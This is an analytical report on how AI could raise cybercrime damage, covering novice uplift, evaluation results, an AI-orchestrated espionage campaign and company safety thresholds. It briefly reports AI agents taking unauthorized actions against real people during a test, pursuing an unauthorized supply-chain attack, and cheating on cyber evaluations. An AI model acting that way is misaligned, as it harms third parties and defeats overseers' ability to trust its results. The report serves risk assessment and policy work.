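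Exploit kits, popular around 2010, were packages of ready-made attacks on web browsers and their plug-ins. Customers could infect large numbers of visitors to a website without understanding the flaws involved. The kits declined after browser makers introduced automatic updates and dropped plug-ins such as Flash. Police also arrested the author of Blackhole, then the leading kit, in 2013. Defenders had an advantage because thousands of customers depended on the same few flaws and suppliers.

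"Booters" are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, often for a small fee. They made such attacks extremely common, and teenagers used them to disconnect one another from online games. Most of the attacks were brief and did little lasting damage. Protection services learned to absorb the traffic, and police repeatedly seized booter sites, though new ones usually replaced them.

Mirai was malware that took over home cameras and routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. In 2016 its creators published the code, and other people quickly built their own networks of hijacked devices. In October of that year, one such network attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites unreachable for many users. But the copies also competed for the same vulnerable devices, and Mirai removed rival malware from the devices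 it infected. *Small World* describes this kind of collision.

Ransomware rented to affiliates was far more damaging financially. It lowered the skill required, but it also solved the problem of getting paid. Victims pay the criminals directly in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment, so the gang doesn't need money mules for each theft. Affiliates could also attack large organizations that would lose more from a shutdown than from paying. In 2021, an attack using rented ransomware led Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier in the eastern United States, to shut down for several days. Companies responded with better backups, and gangs began threatening to publish stolen data as well.

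Herley had mentioned ransomware only as a possible strategy that worked best against people without good backups, and considered bank passwords the best of ordinary users' assets. He was right that access isn't the same as money, but cashing out didn't stay as hard as his argument suggested. These cases suggest that lowering the required skill does much more damage when criminals also find a better way to get paid.

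Exploit kits and booters are a useful but incomplete comparison for AI. A rented tool performs much the same attack for every customer, whereas an AI agent can adapt to each victim and then help write the ransom note, so it can help at several of the stages where earlier novices got stuck. Police also can't shut down a general-purpose AI product with millions of honest users as they would a booter. Its provider can refuse requests and ban accounts, but these controls don't work on open-weight models that attackers run themselves. However, defenders can also use AI, whereas they got little direct benefit from exploit kits and booters.

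### How many more attacks would cause severe damage

Whether more attacks would add up to severe damage depends partly on how much cybercrime costs now, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than 600. Anterola and colleagues cite $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, which is a lower bound because many victims never complain to the FBI. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats the firm's prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations.

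*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the most careful estimate. It reviews 27 earlier estimates and warns that security vendors may benefit from publishing large numbers. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total consists of about $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in spending on defense. The interval is so wide partly because the estimate scales up surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom to the whole world.

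Much of this total is fraud rather than hacking. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. Novices who learn to break into networks would directly increase only part of the total, although stolen personal data also helps fraudsters.

Recent indicators of harm have mostly risen. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion. Swif, a software vendor, cites a UK government review that counted 204 nationally significant incidents in 12 months, up 130%. DeXpose, another vendor, reports that ransomware gangs named 1,592 new victims in the third quarter of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier.

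These figures are weak evidence about novices. A few skilled groups could cause an increase in nationally significant incidents. Gangs usually name victims who have refused to pay or are still negotiating, so the number of named victims can rise while ransom payments fall. The British and ransomware figures also predate the AI agents that made the largest difference in tests and criminal cases in 2026.

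Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 0.2% increase in worldwide damage would add $1 billion a year, a 2% increase $10 billion, and a 20% increase $100 billion. The 20% increase would reach a level that some AI companies treat as a reason for extra safeguards. Lukosiute and colleagues think it could come from making existing attacks more efficient, without any new type of attack.

The average loss in the FBI complaints was about $19,300. At that rate, an extra $1 billion in losses a year would require roughly 52,000 more victims, and an extra $100 billion would require roughly 5.2 million. If every new attacker reached 14 victims, as the man with the coding agents did, it would take about 3,700 attackers to cause $1 billion in losses and about 370,000 to cause $100 billion.

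Breaches of companies often cost more than the frauds that dominate complaints to the FBI. At $100,000 per breach, about 700 attackers could cause $1 billion in damage, and 71,000 could cause $100 billion. It is easy to imagine 700 attackers, but 71,000 would require a mass movement into cybercrime, with enough profitable victims and money launderers to sustain it, and there is no sign of one on the Cambridge forums so far.

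A large increase could still go unnoticed. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect a gradual rise caused by AI, and even an extra $100 billion would fall well within their confidence interval. Their estimate also leaves out interrupted business, lost public services and deaths. If a novice's ransomware closed a hospital for two weeks and the hospital refused to pay, the total would include the bills for consultants, lawyers and new equipment, but not the harm to patients who had to go elsewhere.

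## Uplift that lets one actor mount a large attack

At $100,000 per breach, it takes about 100,000 breaches to cause $10 billion in damage. In June 2017, a Russian operation caused that much damage with one program. AI could let more groups mount attacks on this scale, or let the same groups mount them more often. It could do the work of scarce experts, run many operations at once, or make it possible to attack targets that used to be too difficult. An attacker would still have to avoid detection, get into systems with no internet connection, and keep the damage from reaching the wrong victims.

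### Two attacks from 2017

The Russian program, NotPetya, looked like ransomware but destroyed data whether or not the victim paid. The American and British governments blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers targeted Ukraine, but the program also crippled multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, which had to reinstall about 45,000 computers.

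A month earlier, WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It was real ransomware, and the two governments attributed it to North Korea. Damage estimates vary widely, but the most common are between $4 billion and $8 billion. The attack led British hospitals and clinics to cancel about 19,000 appointments.

Both programs spread with EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers over a network without a password. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it in secret, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many organizations had not installed it.

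| | NotPetya | WannaCry |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own skill | Hijacked the updates of a tax program that many companies in Ukraine used, and combined several ways of spreading | Modest: the payment system worked badly, and the code contained an easily triggered off switch |
| Stolen capability | EternalBlue and a second NSA tool | EternalBlue |
| Chance | Company networks carried it far beyond Ukraine; a power cut in Ghana had protected Maersk's last intact copy of a vital database | A researcher registered a web address that he saw in the code, which turned out to be the off switch |

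WannaCry is a more worrying precedent for AI than NotPetya because it took less skill. The attackers were careless, but one leaked tool was enough for them to cause billions of dollars in damage. An AI system that could find and exploit a comparable flaw would give other careless groups the same ability. For NotPetya, the GRU had to break into a software company unnoticed. It also enabled the malware to spread using stolen passwords, so that it could reach even computers with Microsoft's patch.

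AI had no part in either attack. States could already cause losses above $1 billion in 2017, so what matters is how many other groups could now do the same, and how often.

### Replacing scarce experts

Very few people can find a flaw like the one behind EternalBlue and turn it into a dependable tool. A group without such people has had to buy a tool, steal one or wait for a leak. AI that can do this research removes that limit, even if humans run the rest of the operation. Irregular therefore criticizes early tests for focusing on whether a model could carry out an entire intrusion alone, which hid models' progress on the steps where attackers usually get stuck.

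That progress has been fast. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models' average success rate on the firm's hardest private challenges rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late that year. But these challenges were self-contained puzzles whose designers already knew the solutions.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a newer set of tests that uses real phones, databases and other current products. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in this model. Astra solved 63% of the easy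 challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Irregular estimates difficulty in advance, and Astra's higher score on hard than on medium challenges suggests that these estimates are rough. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite".

Astra found several zero-days along the way. One, in a widely used database system, let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it. EternalBlue gave attackers the same general kind of capability, but many organizations keep their databases off the open internet, which would limit a worm that used this flaw. Another zero-day was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past it.

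Astra barely improved at evading detection, scoring 52% on Irregular's tasks against 51% for the older model. It also did not succeed against any fully hardened target. FrontierCyber doesn't yet penalize a model for setting off alarms, though Irregular lists that as a possible extension. Much of the expert work that AI now does well can take place on the attacker's own computers, where nobody sees the failures. Mistakes have much worse consequences once the attacker is inside the victim's network.

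### Running many operations at once

A skilled team of attackers can manage only so many intrusions at a time. AI agents raise this limit. The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them.

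The Wall Street Journal reported that as many as four of the intrusions, about 13%, succeeded. That rate is low, but the victims were not easy targets. Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* quotes Anthropic's claim that they included major technology corporations.

According to Anthropic, as quoted in AI Era's *GTG-1002*, AI executed 80–90% of tactical operations independently. If people did only the remaining 10–20% of the work, and supervising the AI took no time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. But Irregular notes that people still chose the targets, made the key decisions, and routinely checked the model's output, which sometimes described flaws that didn't exist or misrepresented the victim's data.

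Suppose AI does 90% of the work on each operation, and checking that work takes a fifth as long as doing it by hand. Each operation then takes the team 28% of the original time, 10% for their own share and 18% for checking. They can run about 3.6 times as many operations in the same time, compared with ten times as many if no checking were needed. This would still be a large gain for a team that was already good.

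Some outside experts doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica he didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Other critics complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let defenders check its claims or look for the same attackers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how capable its model appears. Irregular still takes the campaign as evidence that AI can make a skilled team considerably more effective, but concludes that the models of the time could not run such a campaign without people. This more modest conclusion holds whether the AI did 90% of the work or 60%.

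Running operations in parallel also creates new ways to fail. Anthropic could ban the accounts and cut off Claude's help with all the intrusions at once, though a group running an open-weight model on its own machines would not face that risk. An attacker who wants to disable many organizations on the same day must also stay hidden in all of them until then. If the chance of staying hidden in each is 95%, the chance of staying hidden in all 20 is only 36%. Losing one or two would probably not ruin the attack, unless the first victim to notice warned the others.

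### Reaching harder targets

Some targets have been safe because learning how they work took too long. Few hackers know the equipment that controls a power station, for example. Similarly, few attackers could sustain an operation against a large company, according to Irregular, so defenders could plan for a limited number of serious attempts. AI lets an attacker study unfamiliar equipment quickly and examine much more of what a company exposes to the internet.

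The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was weak evidence about its grasp of industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

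Specialized knowledge has therefore become a weaker barrier, but physical separation still protects machines. An AI agent can't reach a machine that has no connection to any network it can enter. Stuxnet's makers probably relied on somebody carrying a removable drive inside. Disruption to physical equipment can also be brief. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating switches manually.

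AI may also make it harder to control the spread of an attack. NotPetya had already escaped its makers' control and hit the Russian oil company Rosneft, among others. AI agents can also widen an attack on their own initiative. AISI disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. In October 2026, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government that wants to disable one factory would see such behavior as a serious defect, but an attacker who wants as much damage as possible might not mind.

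### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's main test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without any passwords. It must steal credentials, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the attack's 32 steps form nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

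| Model | Date of report | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | End of April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026, updated in August | 1 of 10 | 17 |

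The April results for Claude come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Kimi K3's come from a joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3's single success is important because anyone can download the model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

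AISI published both figures for GPT-5.5, 2 of 10 in its report at the end of April and 3 of 10 in a May post that doesn't explain the change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* use the April figure. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* lists 3 for GPT-5.5 and 2 for Mythos Preview, which looks like a mix-up, since AISI's April page gives Mythos Preview 3.

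The difference between 3 and 2 successes in 10 attempts hardly matters statistically. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes and about 3% to 56% with 2. Even with 6 successes, it is 26% to 88%. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in attempts that ended partway.

AISI's blog listed no newer scores on this range as of late November 2026. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between scores.

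**Computing budget.** The results depend heavily on how much text the model may process, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, across AISI's shorter cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore raises it about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses ten times as many additional tokens.

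Even so, the full budget is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and at $46 and $1.19 with the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro also made less progress than the other two. More tokens help only if the model can get past the step where it is stuck.

The simulated range has no defenders trying to stop the agent, and noisy actions carry no penalty. The designers also guaranteed a route to the database. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public stand-in for this kind of ability, but say it does not directly estimate how often real attacks succeed.

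A rough calculation with invented percentages shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an agent completes the range 60% of the time, and defenders have a 2% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed is 0.98³², or 52%, so the overall success rate falls to about 31%. With a 10% chance of detection per step, it falls to about 2%. This suggests that a model that does well on an undefended range could still nearly always fail against a competent security team. Sperisen and colleagues make the related point that tests of attack alone leave out the help that AI gives defenders.

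### What repeated attempts cost

A low success rate may not protect anyone if the attacker can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one challenge, which involved misused encryption, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224 on average. In another, the model had to exploit a known flaw and move through a network, and it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at about $40 each, or $965 per success.

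AISI's range gives similar figures. Attacking its simulated company takes an expert 20 hours. If a model that completes the attack in 3 of 10 attempts cost $85 per attempt, one complete attack would cost about $283. Even at a 10% success rate, it would cost $850, which is within a hobbyist's budget and the $1,000 limit for an OC1 operation.

But this measure works best for an attacker with many possible victims. Someone who wants to break into one particular power company may have to stop after the defenders notice a failed attempt. The table shows the chance that such an attacker succeeds, assuming they keep trying until they get in or alert the defenders.

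| Chance that a failed attempt alerts defenders | Model succeeds in 4.16% of attempts | Model succeeds in 30% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 46% | 90% |
| 50% | 8% | 46% |

The weaker model eventually gets in every time if there is no detection, though at a higher cost. With a 50% chance of detection, it almost always fails, however much money the attacker has. Irregular similarly says that cost matters most to attackers who try many targets, while a state attacking a sensitive target needs a high chance of success in a few attempts. For a single large attack, then, making the model more reliable is usually more dangerous than making it cheaper.

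### Whether experts or novices gain most

One view is that experts gain little because they can already do what the AI does. Irregular writes that well-resourced experts already attack specific targets, and that the bigger change might be that people who could not manage complex attacks before can now carry them out at scale. Most of the test results fit this view, since AI seemed to help weaker participants more than stronger ones in both RAND's trial and the Hack The Box competition.

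The opposing view is that experts gain most because they can direct many agents and notice when one goes wrong. An expert might have rescued some of the attacks that failed in the firewall campaign. Skilled users of criminal forums also gained more from AI than beginners did. Experts can improve the tools as well. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that about $36 of computing could raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40%.

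Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The trials gave each person or team a fixed set of challenges, and an expert who can already solve most of them has little room to improve. They didn't measure how many operations an expert could run at once. Suppose a novice attempts one intrusion a month, and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. Suppose also that an expert who used to attempt two a month with a 60% chance of success can attempt 20 with AI, but with a 40% chance because there is less time to supervise each one. The expert goes from 1.2 successes a month to 8. The novice's tenfold gain is proportionally larger but adds only about one success a year.

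These figures are invented, and no published trial has compared experts and novices who each direct many agents. For a large attack, though, experts probably gain more than novices, because AI has helped least with the parts that most need experience: staying hidden, choosing a target whose failure would hurt many people, and controlling what happens afterward. The main reason for doubt is WannaCry, whose creators lacked much of this expertise but had a tool powerful enough to make up for it.

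### How far states hold back

Even if experts gain the most, many of them work for governments that may not want to cause a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum mentions these governments' regard for international norms, but they also have selfish reasons for caution. A destructive attack invites retaliation and exposes access that was useful for spying. Irregular points out that even a failed attempt can have legal or political consequences and permanently close off that route of attack.

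This restraint exists but is unreliable. The American and British governments attributed NotPetya and WannaCry to states. The United States charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other attacks in 2020, but they remained in Russia, out of its reach, and Irregular notes that public accusations may matter little to some attackers. North Korea has few trading partners to lose. A state at war may also decide that the damage is worth the risk, as Russia apparently did in Ukraine.

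Norms also do little to discourage espionage, which nearly all capable states practice. The Chinese campaign of 2025 was espionage, but a group that has broken into a chemical manufacturer to copy its files may be able to use the same access for sabotage in a later crisis. And a state that intends a limited attack can cause a global one if its program spreads further than planned.

Restraint by states also doesn't help if AI lets a criminal gang or a lone extremist mount the same attack, because such attackers have no territory to defend and may be hard to identify. When an attack needs dozens of specialists, any one of them can refuse to take part or warn the authorities. A person with enough capable AI agents doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The model may still refuse, unless it is an open-weight model whose safeguards the attacker has removed.

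## How company frameworks and laws treat the two kinds

Most company thresholds depend on how difficult an attack a model can carry out or support, so they are better suited to concentrated uplift than to cumulative uplift. A model that helped thousands of novices rob poorly defended businesses might not cross these thresholds. Meta's threshold for fraud is the clearest exception, and OpenAI's "High" level comes close. California's AI safety law doesn't cover such harm because it counts only damage from a single incident.

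### The six companies' thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' cyber thresholds in January 2026. Since then, Google has published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with the same cyber threshold, and Anthropic has replaced its entire policy. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but no new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the table gives the January wording, which those companies may have changed.

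| Company and date of wording | Whose uplift counts | Against which targets | Could many small harms trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2026 | A moderately skilled person, with about an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive security | Software with new, high-value flaws | No |
| Anthropic, replaced in February 2026 | Anyone's | Any, but the attacks must be sophisticated and destructive | Unlikely |
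| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anyone's | Any, but the attacks must have a high impact | Unclear |
| Meta, January 2026 | Anyone's | Corporate networks and popular software with best-practice security; also victims of fraud | Yes, for fraud and scams |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | High: low- to medium-skilled attackers. Critical: low-skilled attackers, or well-resourced experts | High: any, including critical infrastructure. Critical: major flaws, or hardened targets for experts | Not by adding them up, though help for novices can |
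| OpenAI, April 2025 | Anyone's | High: reasonably hardened targets, or any useful flaw. Critical: hardened targets | Yes, in principle, at High |

None of the companies specifies how many attackers a model would have to help, even where the wording describes their skill.

Anthropic's entry is out of date because the Forum took it from a policy that Anthropic replaced with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and now centers on a safety roadmap and published risk reports, so the old cyber wording should not be read as a current commitment. Even under the old policy, Anthropic promised only to investigate cyber operations capabilities and set no fixed safeguards for them. Anthropic can still restrict a model for cyber reasons without a formal threshold, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview.

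### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's two levels roughly match the two kinds of uplift. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI worries that such a model could upset the balance between offense and defense by increasing the volume of existing attacks. That concern is mainly about cumulative harm, although a single team could benefit too.

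OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The company fears that "unilateral actors" could use such a model to cause a catastrophe, perhaps by breaking into military or industrial systems. It requires safeguards for a High model before release, but for a Critical model even during development, so it treats concentrated uplift more strictly.

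*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. Suppose a chatbot let 50,000 fraudsters each handle twice as many victims. The number of attacks would double, but people would still run every one. OpenAI's definition gives two kinds of automation as examples of removing a bottleneck, so OpenAI could count this case too, but the definition doesn't require it to.

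OpenAI's framework exists to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Reaching $200 billion would take 20 attacks like NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage, or 2 million breaches at $100,000 each. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms.

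Many small attacks could together meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because the definition doesn't require the damage to come from one incident. But it doesn't set a period over which to count the damage. If AI added $20 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, the total would reach $200 billion after ten years. Whether that counts as severe harm depends on whether OpenAI counts the damage over one year or ten.

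**Immediate or irreversible harm.** OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe and impossible to achieve with older tools. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or no feasible measure could prevent it. Thousands of thefts spread over a year would probably not meet this last criterion, since victims can improve their defenses and police can make arrests in the meantime.

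The criterion matters more for fraud than for hacking. OpenAI applies it to whole areas and already tracks cybersecurity, so a model rated High in that area needs safeguards even if the harm would build up slowly. But OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the 2025 revision because its risks didn't fit the criteria, and now handles those risks through usage rules and investigations. Help with persuading scam victims could therefore add up to enormous losses without being a cyber capability that the framework tracks.

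The critique of the 2025 framework finds fault with the thresholds but offers a reasonable argument for worrying less about slow harm. It considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes as long as the company controls access to the model, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, people would notice it, and the company could withdraw the model. This argument works well for someone rehearsing a large attack but less well for cumulative harm, because existing cybercrime data are too poor to reveal a gradual increase of even $100 billion a year. It also fails for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

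### Fraud at scale and expected harm

Meta is the only one of the six with a threshold written specifically for cumulative harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one of Meta's three cyber outcomes is widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale, "long form" fraud and scams, which presumably means scams that require extended conversation, such as fake romances. Any number of criminals could meet this threshold, even with small losses per victim, as long as the damage is widespread. But Meta gives no figure for "widespread", and the threshold covers only fraud. The other two outcomes concern break-ins to well-protected companies and zero-days in popular software.

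Google's threshold is harder to interpret. It applies to a model that gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In the earlier invented example, AI added $300 million a year to expected harm both for the crowd of petty criminals and for the single actor with a $10 billion attack. If Google adds up expected harm across all attackers, it should treat the two cases alike, but if "high impact" refers to each attack separately, the crowd doesn't count. Google gives no figure for "severe" that would help settle this.

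The April 2026 version also added a lower tier, called a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google created these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for models that might escape human control, but not for cyber. It says it may add others.

Adding a lower cyber tier might not do much to cover cumulative harm. The tier for weapons refers to attacks that could cause significant harm. A cyber tier with the same wording could lower the size of attack that counts from, say, $1 billion to $100 million, but a $100,000 theft would still be far too small. To include cumulative harm, Google would have to add up the losses from many such thefts.

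Google can take the number of attackers into account after a model has crossed a threshold. When the company decides whether the model is safe enough to release, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models and how much damage they did. But if the threshold excludes small attacks, a model that is useful only for small attacks never reaches this stage.

Google also argues against very costly security for models that are good at manipulating people, partly because that harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself. For cyber, it expects automated defenses and social adaptation to reduce the damage if someone steals a model. That expectation is plausible for large software companies, but less so for hospitals and small firms that take months to install a patch.

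### One model under six frameworks

A hypothetical AI agent lets complete beginners break into organizations with weak passwords or unpatched software, but it can't find zero-days and fails against hardened targets. If it led to 20,000 additional breaches a year at $100,000 each, it would cause $2 billion in harm a year.

Amazon's threshold would not apply, because it requires new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's old wording probably wouldn't apply either, since its examples were zero-days, complex malware and hard-to-detect intrusions. Meta's thresholds for break-ins concern fully patched systems, so Meta would need extra safeguards only if criminals also used the agent for large-scale fraud.

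Google's answer would depend on whether it considers 20,000 small breaches together to be "high impact". OpenAI would probably classify the agent as High, because it automatically finds and exploits flaws that matter in real operations. A known flaw can matter as much as a zero-day if the victim hasn't installed the patch. The agent would fall well short of Critical, which requires success against hardened systems.

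The High level in Microsoft's framework covers help for low- to medium-skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks, so an agent that let a beginner shut down a hospital would qualify. The Critical level includes meaningful help for low-skilled attackers in identifying and exploiting "major vulnerabilities", and the wording doesn't say that these must be new. Read literally, the framework might place the same agent at its highest level, even though Amazon could release that agent without crossing its own threshold.

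If the agent also found a few valuable zero-days, it would cross Amazon's threshold even if only one team ever used it. A few thousand extra beginners would not affect whether it crossed. This threshold is defensible if zero-days are the main route to catastrophe, but not if the worry is a large population of novices.

### When other companies' models become the baseline

Several frameworks let a company consider what attackers could get elsewhere. Amazon's threshold counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". As more capable models become public, a new model must provide more help to reach that threshold.

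Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI when deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. Google reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk if a competitor's model is equally capable and has few safeguards. A model can therefore reach the threshold because AI in general has made attacks much easier, and still be acceptable to release because it makes them no easier than competitors' models do.

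OpenAI's clause is narrower. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only under these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the other release has happened.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

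The companies have a serious reason for such clauses. OpenAI points out that another company's unsafe release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google argues that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. Strict safeguards also block some legitimate requests, including from people trying to defend their own systems. If attackers can switch to a competitor, blocking these requests hinders honest customers without making anyone safer.

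But this reasoning fails when every company applies it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable agents with equally weak safeguards, and the agents together add $100 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. If one company withdrew its agent, nearly all the attackers using it would switch to one of the other four. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its own agent adds almost nothing to that cost.

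In the earlier example of ten successive models, adding up the developers' reports would give the total, but here the five reports add up to almost zero. An outsider could find the real total only by comparing the world with all five agents to a world with none, so proposals for a threshold shared by all developers matter more for cumulative uplift.

OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can lower its safeguards, but they could still allow a large drop. If a competitor blocked only half of all harmful requests, OpenAI could in theory lower its own block rate from 99% to 51% and still block more than the competitor. It would have to conclude that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully changed, which is easier to argue when attackers can already use a product with weaker safeguards. Google's clause doesn't require public notice or safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

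The companies may also overestimate how easily novices switch models. An expert can compare several models and run one privately, but a beginner may give up when their usual chatbot refuses. Safeguards on the most popular products could therefore prevent many petty attacks even when less restricted models exist. The clauses make more sense for determined experts, who will find an alternative.

### Whether the law requires a single incident

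California's SB 53 applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The imagined agent's 20,000 breaches would cost $2 billion in total but would not meet this threshold, because the largest might cost only a few million.

NotPetya would have been large enough, but SB 53 counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a military team used AI to write a second NotPetya and its members released the program themselves, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. The law therefore excludes much concentrated uplift and almost all cumulative uplift.

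Attacks by AI agents would be harder to classify. The man who breached at least 14 companies in 2026 often gave his agents only vague orders, and lawyers could argue about whether this was meaningful oversight. They could also argue about whether one person's 200,000 automated thefts are a single incident. If they are, the law might cover the lone operator but not 40,000 people who together cause the same damage.

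New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and didn't specify that the harm had to come from a single incident. In 2026 they amended the act to follow California's approach closely, including its focus on one large event.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, partly by whether harm can spread at scale, with no minimum death toll or financial loss. The code of practice that helps companies comply with the act covers models that enable "large-scale sophisticated" cyberattacks. A model might do this by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers, which suggests cumulative uplift, or by increasing the impact of an operation, which suggests concentrated uplift. But a company could argue that beginners' attacks on unpatched systems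 aren't sophisticated.

The code also leaves much of the detail to the companies, which must define their own levels of risk. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements in California and Europe. It repeats the European description of cyber risk almost word for word, and gives California's figure of $1 billion from a single incident as an example of severe harm. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy, uses a figure at least 200 times higher, "hundreds of billions". The legal document is therefore much stricter about one large attack, but the internal policy's definition could more easily include many small ones.

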